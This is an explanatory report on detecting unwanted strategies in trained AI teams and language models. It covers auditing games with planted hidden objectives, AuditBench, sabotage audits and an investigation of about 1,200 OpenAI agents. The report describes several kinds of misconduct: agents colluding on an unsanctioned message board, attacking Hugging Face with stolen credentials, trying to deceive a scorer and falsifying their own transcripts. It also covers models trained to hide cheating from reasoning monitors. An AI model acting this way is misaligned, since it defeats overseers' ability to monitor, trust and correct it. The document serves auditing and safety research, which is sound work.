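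The Go experiments show that even a well-designed search can do poorly against a network that has a weakness. During the nine rounds of attack and retraining, three of the nine attackers did relatively poorly against the networks they were training to beat. Someone who had stopped after one of those rounds might have called the network robust. But the ninth attacker could beat all nine networks, and Tseng and colleagues conclude that the three earlier attackers had got stuck during training.

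An opponent that exploits one weakness can also miss another. Wang and colleagues discovered the ring attack only after they blocked the passing trick, because an opponent that already wins 99.9% of its games gains almost nothing by learning a second way to win.

The patrol drones would pose the same problem. In an ordinary patrol, a point on the north fence can go unwatched for up to a minute. A trained intruder that needs 30 seconds to get through would learn to start just after a drone passes, without needing to discover what happens in a north wind. If the designers raised the time needed to 90 seconds, the intruder could get in only when the drones used the unwanted strategy.

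It would then hardly ever succeed, which makes learning slow. Suppose a strong north wind occurs in 2% of episodes and a vehicle is at the gate in 5%, independently, so both occur together in one episode in 1,000. An intruder with an accomplice who could park a vehicle at the gate would meet the bad pattern in one episode in 50. The success of the search may therefore depend on which powers the designers give the intruder before the search starts.

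A MADRID-style search would also have trouble, because it improves on situations that are already somewhat bad, and wind alone or a vehicle alone leaves the drones' patrol unchanged. A grid with wind on one axis and the vehicle's position on the other would solve this by making the search fill the cell where both occur, but the designers would first need to suspect that these two conditions matter.

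Like any test based only on reward, these searches would also miss an unwanted strategy that earns full reward. Comparison with a reference policy can't reveal a mistake that the reference policy also makes.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

Planting strategies lets researchers measure how well investigators find them. If investigators find k of n planted strategies, their detection rate is roughly k/n. Anthropic's 2025 auditing game did this with one language model and four teams of people. It tested whether an alignment audit, a systematic search for unwanted tendencies in a model, would find a problem known to be there.

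The hidden objective concerned the reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers during training. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the designers trained the language model on documents about some 50 supposed biases in reward models, then trained it to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. In the replication, for example, the model recommended films or encouraged people to vote when neither was relevant to the question. This resembles an unwanted strategy in a game-playing team, since the model pursues a high score in a way its users would not want.

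*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. With only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for this 75% detection rate runs from about 19% to 99%. All four teams examined the same model, so the result can't show how they would have done with a different objective.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI investigators that can play the same game repeatedly, whereas people can't play it again once they know the answer. One investigator solved the 2025 game in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early ideas, and combining the findings of many copies raised the success rate to 42%. These figures may be too high because the researchers also used this game while developing the investigator.

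Winning depended on tools for examining the model's internal state and searching its training data. Searching the training data would be less useful for an agent team trained by reinforcement learning, because that training leaves recordings of play but no documents that state the strategy.

A detection rate can depend heavily on the details of training. Two simple ways of prompting the model to reveal its objective worked in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original model, but almost never worked on the replica, which used a different base model.

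### Fifty-six models with planted behaviors

AuditBench measures this on a larger scale. Its 56 language models cover 14 planted behaviors, including flattery, a hidden loyalty to one country's interests and a habit of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Each behavior appears in four models, one for each combination of two ways of teaching the behavior and two ways of training the model not to admit it. An AI investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each examination, and succeeded if any of them was right.

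The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool, which automatically generated many varied texts for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Another tool, meant to make the model more honest by altering its internal state, lowered success to 22.3%. With this tool, models often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed the false leads.

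The averages hide large differences between behaviors and between types of training. Using conversation alone, the investigator identified an exaggerated concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% on the models with the easiest type of training and 22.2% on those with the hardest. A detection rate therefore applies only to a particular combination of method, behavior and training, and nobody knows which combination most resembles a problem that arises on its own.

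Some investigators had the evidence but misread it. One planted behavior was a tone that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The investigator had access to summaries that described this directly, but it mistook the pattern for flattery. An analyst who misnames a behavior cluster makes much the same mistake.

Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behavior to find, so the success rates don't show how often an investigator would wrongly accuse a harmless model. An investigator who accused every model would never miss one with a hidden behavior. False accusations do occur. In Taylor and colleagues' game, investigators at first accused all three harmless models and missed one of the two that were underperforming.

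In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Anthropic's model Claude to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data, but did not train them to hide it. An automated auditor tested these and two harmless versions in about 2,100 conversations, and a human auditor then had two hours to review the results. The human classified all five versions correctly, which had a 1 in 32 chance of happening by random guessing.

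The automated auditor identified only one of the three saboteurs through its report and average scores. It had almost always flagged sabotage correctly in individual conversations, but lost this evidence when it combined thousands of them. The human found most of the incriminating cases by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

### Whether planted strategies resemble natural ones

A planted behavior may be easier to find than a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the narrow training used to plant a behavior changes a small and recognizable part of a model's internal state, while a behavior that emerges from broad training may be more diffuse. The investigators also know they are in a game, so they have good reason to keep looking, whereas someone reviewing a real team may stop after a week because nothing seems to be there.

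A planted strategy may be harder to find than one a model develops itself. Designers of a game can train a model specifically to defeat the investigators, and a developer can tie behavior to a rare trigger that ordinary tests miss. Taylor and colleagues note that when a model is directly trained to underperform, investigators can't detect the underperformance by reading the model's reasoning. A model that developed such a strategy itself might reveal it in writing, or might adapt to resist the investigators.

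In teams trained in games, strategies that emerge naturally are probably easier to detect in one respect, because the agents haven't been trained to hide them. Nobody trained the hide-and-seek agents to conceal box surfing, and it was obvious to anyone who watched the right episode. Observers are more likely to miss such a strategy because it is rare, or because they don't see that it matters, than because the agents deliberately conceal it. Detection rates from models trained to keep secrets may therefore be a poor guide to how often observers would detect strategies in these teams.

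### Planting a strategy in a team

All of these behaviors were planted in single models. A strategy planted in a team could depend on how its members divide the work, in which case auditing each member separately would miss it.

A fair trial might give investigators 40 patrol teams, 20 of which leave part of the fence unguarded under some condition, without telling them how many are faulty. If they identified 18 of the 20, the detection rate would be 90%, with a 95% interval from about 68% to 99%. The false alarm rate would be the share of the 20 sound teams that investigators wrongly called faulty. Researchers could test adversary training the same way, by counting how often a trained intruder finds the gap.

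The planted faults would have to be as rare as the ones that worry the designers. A random sample of 400 episodes has only a 33% chance of including a fault that occurs in one episode in 1,000, so investigators who rely on watching those episodes can detect it at most 33% of the time, however skilled they are. A 90% detection rate on faults that appear in one episode in ten would not show how well they would do with the north fence.

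## Reconstructing what 1,200 language-model agents did (2026)

In an auditing game, the designers know what they planted and can tell investigators what they missed, but nobody can do this after a real incident. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what about 1,200 language-model agents at OpenAI did over five days in July 2026. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, and their report is unusually open about the mistakes they made along the way.

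### What happened

OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark for computer hacking. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. This was impossible for an estimated 30–40% of the programs, which the benchmark's creators had not intended.

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but on the evening of July 8, an agent with an impossible task started an unsanctioned message board and asked for help. More than 50 others joined within hours. The agents soon found a way to work out any flag without breaking into the program that held it.

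Submitting those flags would have earned full marks. But the agents had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained by another route. Hundreds spent days looking for ways to deceive a check that OpenAI wasn't running. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

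About 95% of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype not intended for release. The rest ran on the public model GPT-5.6 Sol. Like the Minecraft players, these agents are a borderline case of a trained team. Their roles formed during the incident, although one researcher told the investigators that earlier training had included some collaboration between agents.

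### From raw entries to a description

The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. The copy had 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. The transcripts included the agents' written reasoning and often ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words).

They sorted the board's entries with rules that match wording, such as an opening word that marks a question. For July 7 to 13, the rules gave these totals:

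| Category | Number |
|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Coordination, such as "hold" or "stop" | 3,810 |
| Automated logs | 3,115 |
| Files | 5,161 |

The rows add up to about 75,000 messages and files. The report also gives a total of about 63,000 messages, which is the sum of the first three rows. Coordination makes up only 5% of the messages, but the rules probably undercount it, since they would count an order phrased as a request in the second row.

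Single messages were hard to understand out of context, so the investigators also worked from the transcripts. In each section of a transcript, GPT-5.6 Sol picked out the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read. Matching the two lists showed who had responded to whom. Another model then sorted the messages into 56 kinds of work. It could not reliably separate attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to alter logs, so the investigators merged the two categories.

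The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators filled these in from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. If it saw the time t₁ at step i and t₂ at step j, they estimated the time of a step k in between as

t = t₁ + (t₂ − t₁) × (k − i) / (j − i).

If an agent saw 10:00 and then, 40 steps later, 10:20, the method places the tenth of those steps at about 10:05. The investigators tested it by hiding about 139,000 known times, one at a time, and estimating each from its neighbors. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, but the largest error was about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the test is weak evidence of accuracy over long stretches without a clock. Timing errors could affect claims about who invented what. Three agents seem to have falsified entries in their transcripts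 before the agent whose announcement spread the idea did, but the investigators allow that the three agents' timestamps may be wrong.

Finally, they ran twelve classifier sweeps. In each, GPT-5.6 Sol read all the transcripts to find one kind of behavior, such as joining the attack, helping other agents, deceiving humans or trying to warn them. It listed relevant entries and rated each from 1 to 5. A second AI agent read the highest-rated entries and some random ones, then wrote up its conclusions. The figure of 700 attackers comes from one of these sweeps.

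The investigators ran out of time to use much of the analysis from three of the sweeps, including those on joint projects and team structure, so the report drew little on the most systematic evidence about how the agents organized themselves.

### Coordinators, recruiters and volunteers

The 1,200 agents wrote to one another, so the investigators could look for roles directly, whereas Riedl had to infer coordination from the numbers guessed by agents that did not communicate.

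The clearest role is that of a coordinator. Ten hours after the board began, its founder gave its notes to a newcomer that had the same impossible task and a much larger budget, which allowed it to run for longer. The report calls this newcomer PHASEONE[big], with part of its name redacted. It divided the work of deceiving the scorer among other agents and sent hundreds of assignments, an estimated 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Recipients often passed parts of their work on. Of 30 randomly sampled agents, 9 had at some point received work that originated with PHASEONE[big]. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 15% to 49%.

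PHASEONE[big] also appointed recruiters. They looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that might ruin their own tasks but would give the others information about the scorer. Some volunteers crashed or ended their own runs. One recruiter pressed a hesitant agent by arguing that the scorer would reject its work anyway, while the experiment's result could save hundreds of others.

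Coordinating fits the definition of a role well, because PHASEONE[big] did it for days. Volunteering is less stable, since an agent usually did it once, near the end of its run.

The transcripts also give better causal evidence than recordings of play. In FortAttack, nobody could tell whether the lone attacker held back because the others were drawing fire. With the transcripts, the investigators could trace an assignment from the agent that wrote it to the agent that read it and acted on it. But many agents were already working on these projects before PHASEONE[big] began assigning the work, so some would probably have done the same work without an assignment.

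By early on July 12, the eleven most important coordinators of the attack had all stopped running, and activity then fell sharply. This was close to a natural experiment, but the loss of the coordinators may not explain the drop, because many ordinary agents stopped at the same time and the attack had produced little useful information about the scorer. Running the agents again without a coordinator would be a proper test, but the investigators had no access to the internal model.

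Orders seem to have mattered less for joining the attack. AI analysts examined the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tagged their stated reasons for joining. Of these agents, 97 cited information about the scorer or access to it, 25 cited an assignment or division of labor, and 21 cited helping other agents. The investigators did not check these tags in detail. If the tags are roughly right, most agents joined on their own initiative.

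### How the picture changed with more data

The investigators began with about 80 transcripts and soon received 200 more. OpenAI had chosen these 285 or so by searching for signs of the break-in. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators drew random messages from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. If the collection contains the transcripts for c out of n sampled messages, it covers roughly c/n of the activity on the board.

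The investigators could at first trace only 3 of 15 sampled messages about the attack. OpenAI later traced 6 of the same 15, then tried about 300 such messages and traced 25%. Allowing for some that its search missed, the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, which partly overlapped with the first set. It used a simpler rule this time, selecting any ExploitGym agent whose transcript mentioned the board. The investigators sampled 100 messages, this time of all kinds. They traced 93 to the exact action that posted them and six more to a likely author, but found no author for the remaining one.

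*Reconstructing what 1,200 language-model agents did* concludes that the agents in its collection were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity. That is a reasonable best estimate, though the 95% confidence interval for 99 out of 100 starts just below 95%. The paper estimates that the transcripts record a smaller share of the activity, a bit over 90%, because many of them have gaps or end early.

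Message tracing is more likely to sample agents that posted more, and it cannot sample an agent that only read the board. It also misses communication outside the board, such as the files these agents sometimes exchanged through outside services. The designers of the patrol drones could check their flight logs in a similar way, by taking random sightings from a fixed camera at the fence and looking for each one in the logs. But an unguarded fence produces no sightings, so the check would show only whether the logs were complete.

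The larger collection changed the description substantially. From the first set, the investigators had thought "PHASEONE" was a phase of some large project. They learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name, usually the main coordinator's, and that agents had falsified entries in the transcripts themselves.

A lack of data probably doesn't explain that second omission. The investigators eventually found falsified entries in 96 of the 1,300 transcripts, so a random sample of 285 would contain about 21 such transcripts. The first set wasn't random, but it may well have included some. An earlier sweep for deception had missed the falsified entries, and the investigators wrote a sweep for them only after noticing examples during follow-up work. As with probes and counts of named tactics, they had to know what to look for.

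### Counting altered records

In 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, the record of what the agent did or what it got back is false in at least one place. All the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. In their reasoning, the agents describe these tests as preparation for deceiving the imagined scorer, not people.

The true share is probably higher than 7%, because the sweep missed several cases the investigators already knew about, including one by the board's founder. A very successful falsification might leave no trace. The investigators think this unlikely because they would expect to see attempts of intermediate skill first, and they saw none. That reasoning is good for a technique that agents developed in public over several days. It is weaker for the days after July 13, when agents gained further access to OpenAI's own systems, but the investigation did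 not cover that period.

The number of agents *interested* in tampering depends even more on definitions. The final sweep used a narrow criterion and found that at least 20% were interested, or at least 260 of 1,300 transcripts. Earlier estimates used a looser criterion that included other ways of tampering with the scorer, and came to around 50%, or around 650 transcripts. Either figure could be correct under its own definition, so comparing this incident with another would require applying the same criterion to both. The report gives no measure of agreement between the classifier and human readers.

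### AI analysts reading AI agents

The three investigators could not have read this material in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol agents. The agents used about $400,000 worth of computing credits and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also more than the investigators could check.

Some of the errors the investigators caught were serious. One AI analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under an innocent-sounding description. The analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review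 the account, it suggested that the first analyst had overstated the problem.

False alarms were also common. The sweep for agents that considered warning a human returned ten hits, of which only three to six were real, and none of those agents actually warned a human. Investigators can correct false alarms by reading the hits, but this doesn't reveal the cases a sweep missed.

Planting known examples would help here, as it does in auditing games. If the investigators had added 40 transcripts with known falsifications and the sweep had found 30, its detection rate would be 75%. In that case, 96 real finds would suggest a true total of about 128, provided the planted cases were as hard to find as the real ones.

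GPT-5.6 Sol also had something like a conflict of interest in its analysis, because it was one of the two models involved in the incident and had cooperated with other agents in activity it recognized as out of bounds. The investigators never caught it lying in the analysis, but they are not confident that they would have. Repeating a few of the sweeps with another developer's model would have been a useful check.

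### How far to trust written reasoning

This description is richer than the ones from games largely because it draws on the agents' written reasoning. Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, then joined the attack anyway. Without the reasoning, an observer might have thought that they had misunderstood their instructions.

The agents worked hard to disguise their actions, but a search for attempts to disguise their reasoning found none. The investigators are unsure why, but suggest it may be partly because OpenAI tries not to train on written reasoning.

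In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI penalized a model during training when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to hide the intention and went on cheating. A classifier that reads only the reasoning could easily miss such cheating. Reasoning may also be less informative when a model recognizes that it is being tested.

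Even candid reasoning doesn't fully explain an agent's behavior. A stated motive may play no part in what the agent does, just as a network may not use a fact that a probe finds in it. The motive is more convincing when the agent sacrifices something to act on it, as when it writes that an experiment will help only its peers and then runs it even though this sets back its own task. A stronger test would be to edit the reasoning partway through a run and see whether the agent acts differently.

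Outside readers have much less evidence than the investigators did. OpenAI allowed the report to quote only thirty raw excerpts of reasoning. The rest are paraphrases, some with marks around passages the investigators weren't sure they had understood.

The altered transcripts also raise the problem of how to protect the records. METR argued in October 2026 that developers should treat the tools they use to observe agents as critical to security, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehavior.

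### A second message board

On September 4, nine days after the report came out, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* described about 18,000 posts by agents on an old, little-used German-language wiki. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's. They were working on timed questions that required web searches, and they used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. OpenAI had apparently meant them to read the internet but not write to it.

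These agents first managed to post on May 24. Their activity jumped on June 16 and stopped abruptly on June 22, more than two weeks before the ExploitGym agents started their main board. The finders believe this was a different group from the one that attacked Hugging Face, and the different task and dates support that.

The finders' evidence has nearly the opposite strengths to that of Wijk and colleagues. The finders published their copy of the posts, with personal information removed, so anyone can check their account. But they had none of the agents' written reasoning and describe their reconstruction as a best guess. They can show that one agent asked for an answer and another supplied it, although they have much less evidence about why.

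The discovery doesn't contradict the earlier report, whose completeness figures apply to one board during one week. A footnote in the report mentions that several researchers had described a general tendency among these models to set up improvised boards since at least May. But someone who read only that 99 of 100 messages had a likely author could easily have concluded that investigators now knew about nearly all the unsanctioned communication between OpenAI's agents.

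### Who set the terms

OpenAI chose the dates for the investigation and could remove any non-public information from the report, except for a general account of its scope and terms. In a letter to the company, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited New York Times reporting that OpenAI had dictated the terms and allowed data from only one week. This is nearly right. The official period began on June 26, but virtually all the data came from July 7 or later. The office also pointed to the second board as a sign that the operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged. If the people who found the board are right that a different group used it, the board is evidence of a wider pattern of behavior, not of a larger attack. The Office of Representative Casar complained separately that OpenAI had not released the logs.

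Wijk and colleagues partly address such criticism in the report. They acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that they were aware they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. They say this affected their judgment during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. They also say OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions except where noted in the report. METR took no payment beyond the computing credits, and OpenAI twice invited the investigators back when their data proved inadequate.

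That is a fair answer to anyone who suspects the findings are false, but not to anyone who objects that the scope was too narrow. The Decoder reported that in July, before the investigation began, METR had proposed that outside investigators look into the root causes of serious incidents. The agreement with OpenAI left out three of the topics METR had listed: whether the behavior was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior. Studying the second would probably have required new experiments with the internal model, which OpenAI had deactivated and closed even to its own researchers.

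## What it proves when no unwanted strategy is found

Wijk and colleagues had an incident to explain, but the people who review a new team before deployment usually have only recordings in which nothing looks wrong. They have to decide how strongly those recordings support the conclusion that the team has no unwanted strategy, which they can partly calculate.

### The rule of three

Suppose an unwanted strategy appears in a share p of episodes, independently each time. The chance of n clean episodes in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

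(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

If an unwanted strategy appears in none of n independent episodes, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than this bound, n clean episodes would occur less than 5% of the time.

If the patrol drones never abandon the north fence in 400 test episodes, the upper bound on the rate of this fault is 0.75%, or 75 cases in 10,000 missions. The actual rate is 0.1%, so a clean result is compatible with the fault.

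The bound also assumes that reviewers notice every case. If they notice only half, they see the strategy at a rate of p/2, and the bound doubles to 1.5%, or up to 150 cases in 10,000 missions. In general, the bound is 3/(dn), where d is the chance of noticing the strategy in an episode that contains it.

This correction works only if reviewers miss cases at random, for example because they are tired. Suppose instead there is a 50% chance that their method cannot detect the strategy at all, because the features it uses omit the relevant fact. The chance of finding nothing is then at least 50% however many episodes they run, so no amount of testing lowers the 95% bound.

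Showing that an unwanted strategy occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 episodes takes about 30,000 episodes in which it never appears. Simulating that many is feasible, since Gavin and Bronz ran 10,000 for every pairing of pursuers and evader. Reviewing them is harder, because a person spending one minute on each would need 500 hours, though a computer can check them for any outcome that someone has thought to forbid.

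A low rate can still mean a failure at some point in a long deployment. If every rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely before testing, the chance that the next N missions are all clean, after n clean tests, is

(n + 1) / (n + N + 1).

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the drones would have only about an even chance of completing 10,000 missions without one. This estimate starts from the pessimistic assumption that a team that fails half the time is as likely as one that almost never fails. A designer who wants to claim better odds has to justify a more favorable assumption with something other than the tests.

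### The chance of seeing something new

The rule of three applies to a strategy that reviewers would recognize if they saw it. The Good–Turing estimate covers strategies that have not yet appeared. If f₁ strategies appeared exactly once in n episodes, the chance that the next episode shows a new one is roughly f₁/n. For example, if six strategies appeared exactly once in 1,000 episodes, that chance is about 0.6%.

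To see why this works, let each episode show one strategy, and let strategy k have probability pₖ. The expected number of strategies seen exactly once is

E[f₁] = Σ n pₖ(1 − pₖ)ⁿ⁻¹.

Dividing by n leaves Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is exactly the chance that an episode shows a strategy absent from the n − 1 others. Computing the estimate amounts to treating each recorded episode in turn as the new one and checking whether its strategy appears in any of the others.

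At 0.6%, about 60 of the next 10,000 missions would show strategies that never appeared in the tests. Most of these could be harmless, since the estimate covers any new strategy, harmful or not. The estimate also depends on how finely the analyst divides behavior. Merging the six rare strategies into broader categories would lower it to zero, even though the team's behavior would be the same.

The estimate can also be badly wrong for a team with a single rare fault. Suppose the drones have a 0.1% chance of abandoning the north fence in any episode, and the analyst counts everything else they do as ordinary patrolling. In 1,000 episodes, there is a 37% chance that they never abandon the fence and a 37% chance that they do so exactly once. If they never do it, the estimate is zero, although the true chance is 0.1%. If they do it once, the estimate is 0.1%, but the analyst has already seen the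 fault. These errors cancel on average over many repetitions of the test, but that is little help to an analyst who runs it once. Good–Turing is more useful for teams with many rare habits, where a long list of behaviors seen only once suggests that others remain unseen.

### How far a clean report should change a belief

Designers may also want the probability that the team has an unwanted strategy at all. Let U mean that it has one. By Bayes' rule,

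P(U | clean) = P(U)(1 − d) / [P(U)(1 − d) + (1 − P(U))(1 − f)].

Here d is the detection rate of the whole method, which researchers can estimate by planting strategies, and f is the share of sound teams that the method wrongly flags. If f is zero and the initial probability of an unwanted strategy is 20%, a clean report lowers that probability to 0.08/0.88, or about 9%, when d is 60%. When d is only 10%, the probability falls to 0.18/0.98, or about 18%.

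| Detection rate | Starting from 5% | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5% | 18% | 47% |
| 60% | 2.1% | 9% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 2.4% | 9% |
| 96% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 3.8% |

If a team has a 20% chance of having an unwanted strategy, a search that finds nothing lowers that chance to 1% only if the method detects about 96% of such strategies. The best set of tools in AuditBench detected 58%, and it was tested on single language models. False alarms make less difference. If a method detects 60% of cases, finding nothing lowers the chance to 9% when there are no false alarms, and to 11% when the method wrongly flags a fifth of sound teams.

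Using two methods helps if they fail for different reasons. Two independent methods that each detect 60% of unwanted strategies would together miss 16%, and two clean reports would lower the probability that such a strategy exists from 20% to 4%. But if both methods use the same recordings, with the same feature missing, they will tend to miss the same cases, and the probability will stay closer to 9%, as it would after one clean report.

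The starting probability that a team has an unwanted strategy matters as much as the detection rate, and reviewers have hardly any data for choosing it. Two reviewers can agree on every fact about the tests and still disagree about deployment because one started at 5% and the other at 50%. It would help if reviewers reported the starting probability they used.

### When the test episodes are not a fair sample

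All of these calculations need independent episodes drawn from the conditions the team will meet in use. That assumption fails in several ways.

Test conditions may differ from those at the site. Even a simulator that produces every relevant condition may produce some of them too often or too rarely. The drones' fault occurs only in strong north winds, which are present in 2% of test episodes. At a site where these winds blow 30% of the time, the same policy would fail in 1.5% of missions, 15 times as often as in the tests.

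A designer who correctly suspects which conditions cause failures can test the team under those conditions. Suppose a different patrol team passes 400 episodes that all include the wind and the vehicle. By the rule of three, it fails in at most 0.75% of such episodes. The combination arises in one mission in 1,000, so this cause accounts for at most 7.5 failures per million missions. That bound is 1,000 times tighter than 400 ordinary episodes would give.

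A failure rate is less meaningful when an opponent can choose the conditions. An intruder who knows about the gap can park a vehicle at the gate, wait for the wind, and find the north fence open every time. As with KataGo's weakness against rings, whether the fault exists then matters far more than how often it appears in a random sample.

Agents that share a policy are not independent samples either. Three drones over 400 episodes do not amount to 1,200 tests, since the same network controls all three and they fly in the same weather. A standard correction for samples that come in groups of m, with correlation r within each group, is

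effective sample = total / (1 + (m − 1)r).

With r = 1, the 1,200 drone flights count as 400. With r = 0.5 they count as 600.

Episodes from one training run also support claims only about that run's policy. Researchers need many runs to say that a training method produces sound teams. After three clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the share of runs that go wrong is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%. The 3/n shortcut doesn't work for numbers this small. Language-model agents add another kind of dependence because they can pass on what they find, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board. Testing each of those agents alone would have given a poor estimate of what the group would do.

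Continued training changes the policy that was tested. If the update was small, a clean record for last month's checkpoint is some evidence about this month's, but nobody has a reliable rule for how much. The cautious course is to restart the count of clean episodes after each update. A team updated monthly would then need 360,000 clean episodes a year to keep its bound at 1 in 10,000.

Finally, a model may recognize that it is being tested. Suppose a language model suspects this in 96% of its test episodes. If it passes 400 episodes, it will have had no such suspicion in only about 16 of them. Those 16 give an upper bound of 17% on how often it uses the unwanted strategy when it doesn't suspect a test, compared with the 0.75% bound from all 400.

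That calculation assumes the worst case, in which a model's behavior when it suspects a test is no guide to its behavior when it doesn't. A model may suspect a test and still act as it otherwise would, but counting all 400 episodes requires evidence of this, for instance from an experiment that varies the model's suspicion and measures whether its behavior changes. A small patrol policy has no concept of a test, but it may still respond to some difference between simulated and real wind, which would weaken the evidence in much the same way.

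### Forecasting rare behavior from small samples

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) tries to estimate how often trained agents fail in simulated driving and humanoid control, without waiting for rare failures to happen. Its method learns to predict failures from weaker versions of the agent, which fail more often, and then tests the final agent in situations where the predictor rates failure as likely.

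Choosing hard situations would inflate the failure rate, so each failure gets a weight to compensate:

estimated rate = (1/n) Σ (failure in episode i) × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ).

P is how often situation x occurs in use, and Q is how often the testers chose it. If the drones' testers put the wind and the vehicle in half of their 400 episodes, they would see about 200 failures. Each would have weight 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and the estimate would be 200 × 0.002/400 = 0.001, which is correct. Uesato and colleagues found failures and estimated their rates orders of magnitude faster than random testing did. But the approach depends on weaker versions failing in the same situations. Earlier checkpoints would show no sign of a strategy that appears only late in training, like box surfing.

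Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead extrapolate from a test set to much larger numbers of queries. For each test query, they estimate the probability p that a model responds with a specified bad behavior, even if it has never done so. They convert p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). For the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is roughly a straight line when plotted against ψ, and they extend this line to make the extrapolation.

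Suppose 1 query in 100 scores above −2 (a 0.06% chance of the bad behavior) and 1 in 1,000 scores above −1.5 (a 1.1% chance). If the line continues, 1 query in a million should score above 0 (a 37% chance). A test of 1,000 queries would probably have shown no bad behavior. Jones and colleagues made useful forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

This is real progress on the sampling problem, but it works only when risk rises gradually enough to extrapolate. The patrol drones' chance of abandoning the fence is practically zero in every ordinary episode and practically one under the trigger, so a sample without the trigger contains no trend to extend. The researcher also has to name the behavior beforehand, as with a probe.

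### The cases for and against relying on a description

The best argument for characterization is its record of finding things. Zhong and colleagues discovered a flaw in Commit0 that had inflated scores, and a single confirmed exploit needs no confidence interval. A description also shows testers where to look. An analyst who notices a drone hesitating in a north wind can put that wind into every later test, and targeted tests of this kind can be worth a thousand times their number in random ones. It is usually cheap too, because the recordings already exist. If a day spent on the smallest clusters lowers the probability of an unwanted strategy from 20% to 9%, few other precautions offer as much for the price. (The OpenAI investigation is an exception.)

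The best argument against relying on a clean report is that nobody knows the detection rate for the strategies that matter. Researchers have measured rates mainly for behaviors they planted in single models. A reviewer of a trained team therefore can't say whether a clean report leaves an 18% or a 2% chance that the team has an unwanted strategy. A detailed account of roles and phases may make readers more confident without making the method any more likely to catch a fault.

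Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) goes further in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*. He argues that the law requires a weapon's choices to be fully predictable and explainable ahead of time, and that the choices of weapons with emergent behavior are not. He cites the hide-and-seek paper for such behavior. Box surfing supports his point about prediction, but a military could freeze a policy before testing it. Human soldiers wouldn't meet a standard of full prediction either.

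When a drone flies behind enemy lines with its communications jammed, nobody can check what it saw or targeted, even afterward. Every method of characterization starts from recordings. If the missions that differ most from the tests leave no recordings, an unwanted strategy could recur for months without anyone adding it to the description of the team's strategies.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to. A description of a team's strategies can be well worth the effort as a way to search for faults and still be a poor reason to deploy the team when one failure could kill someone.

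### What US rules on autonomous weapons ask of testing

The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, still treated the update as pending on July 24. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* lists no version later than January 2023.

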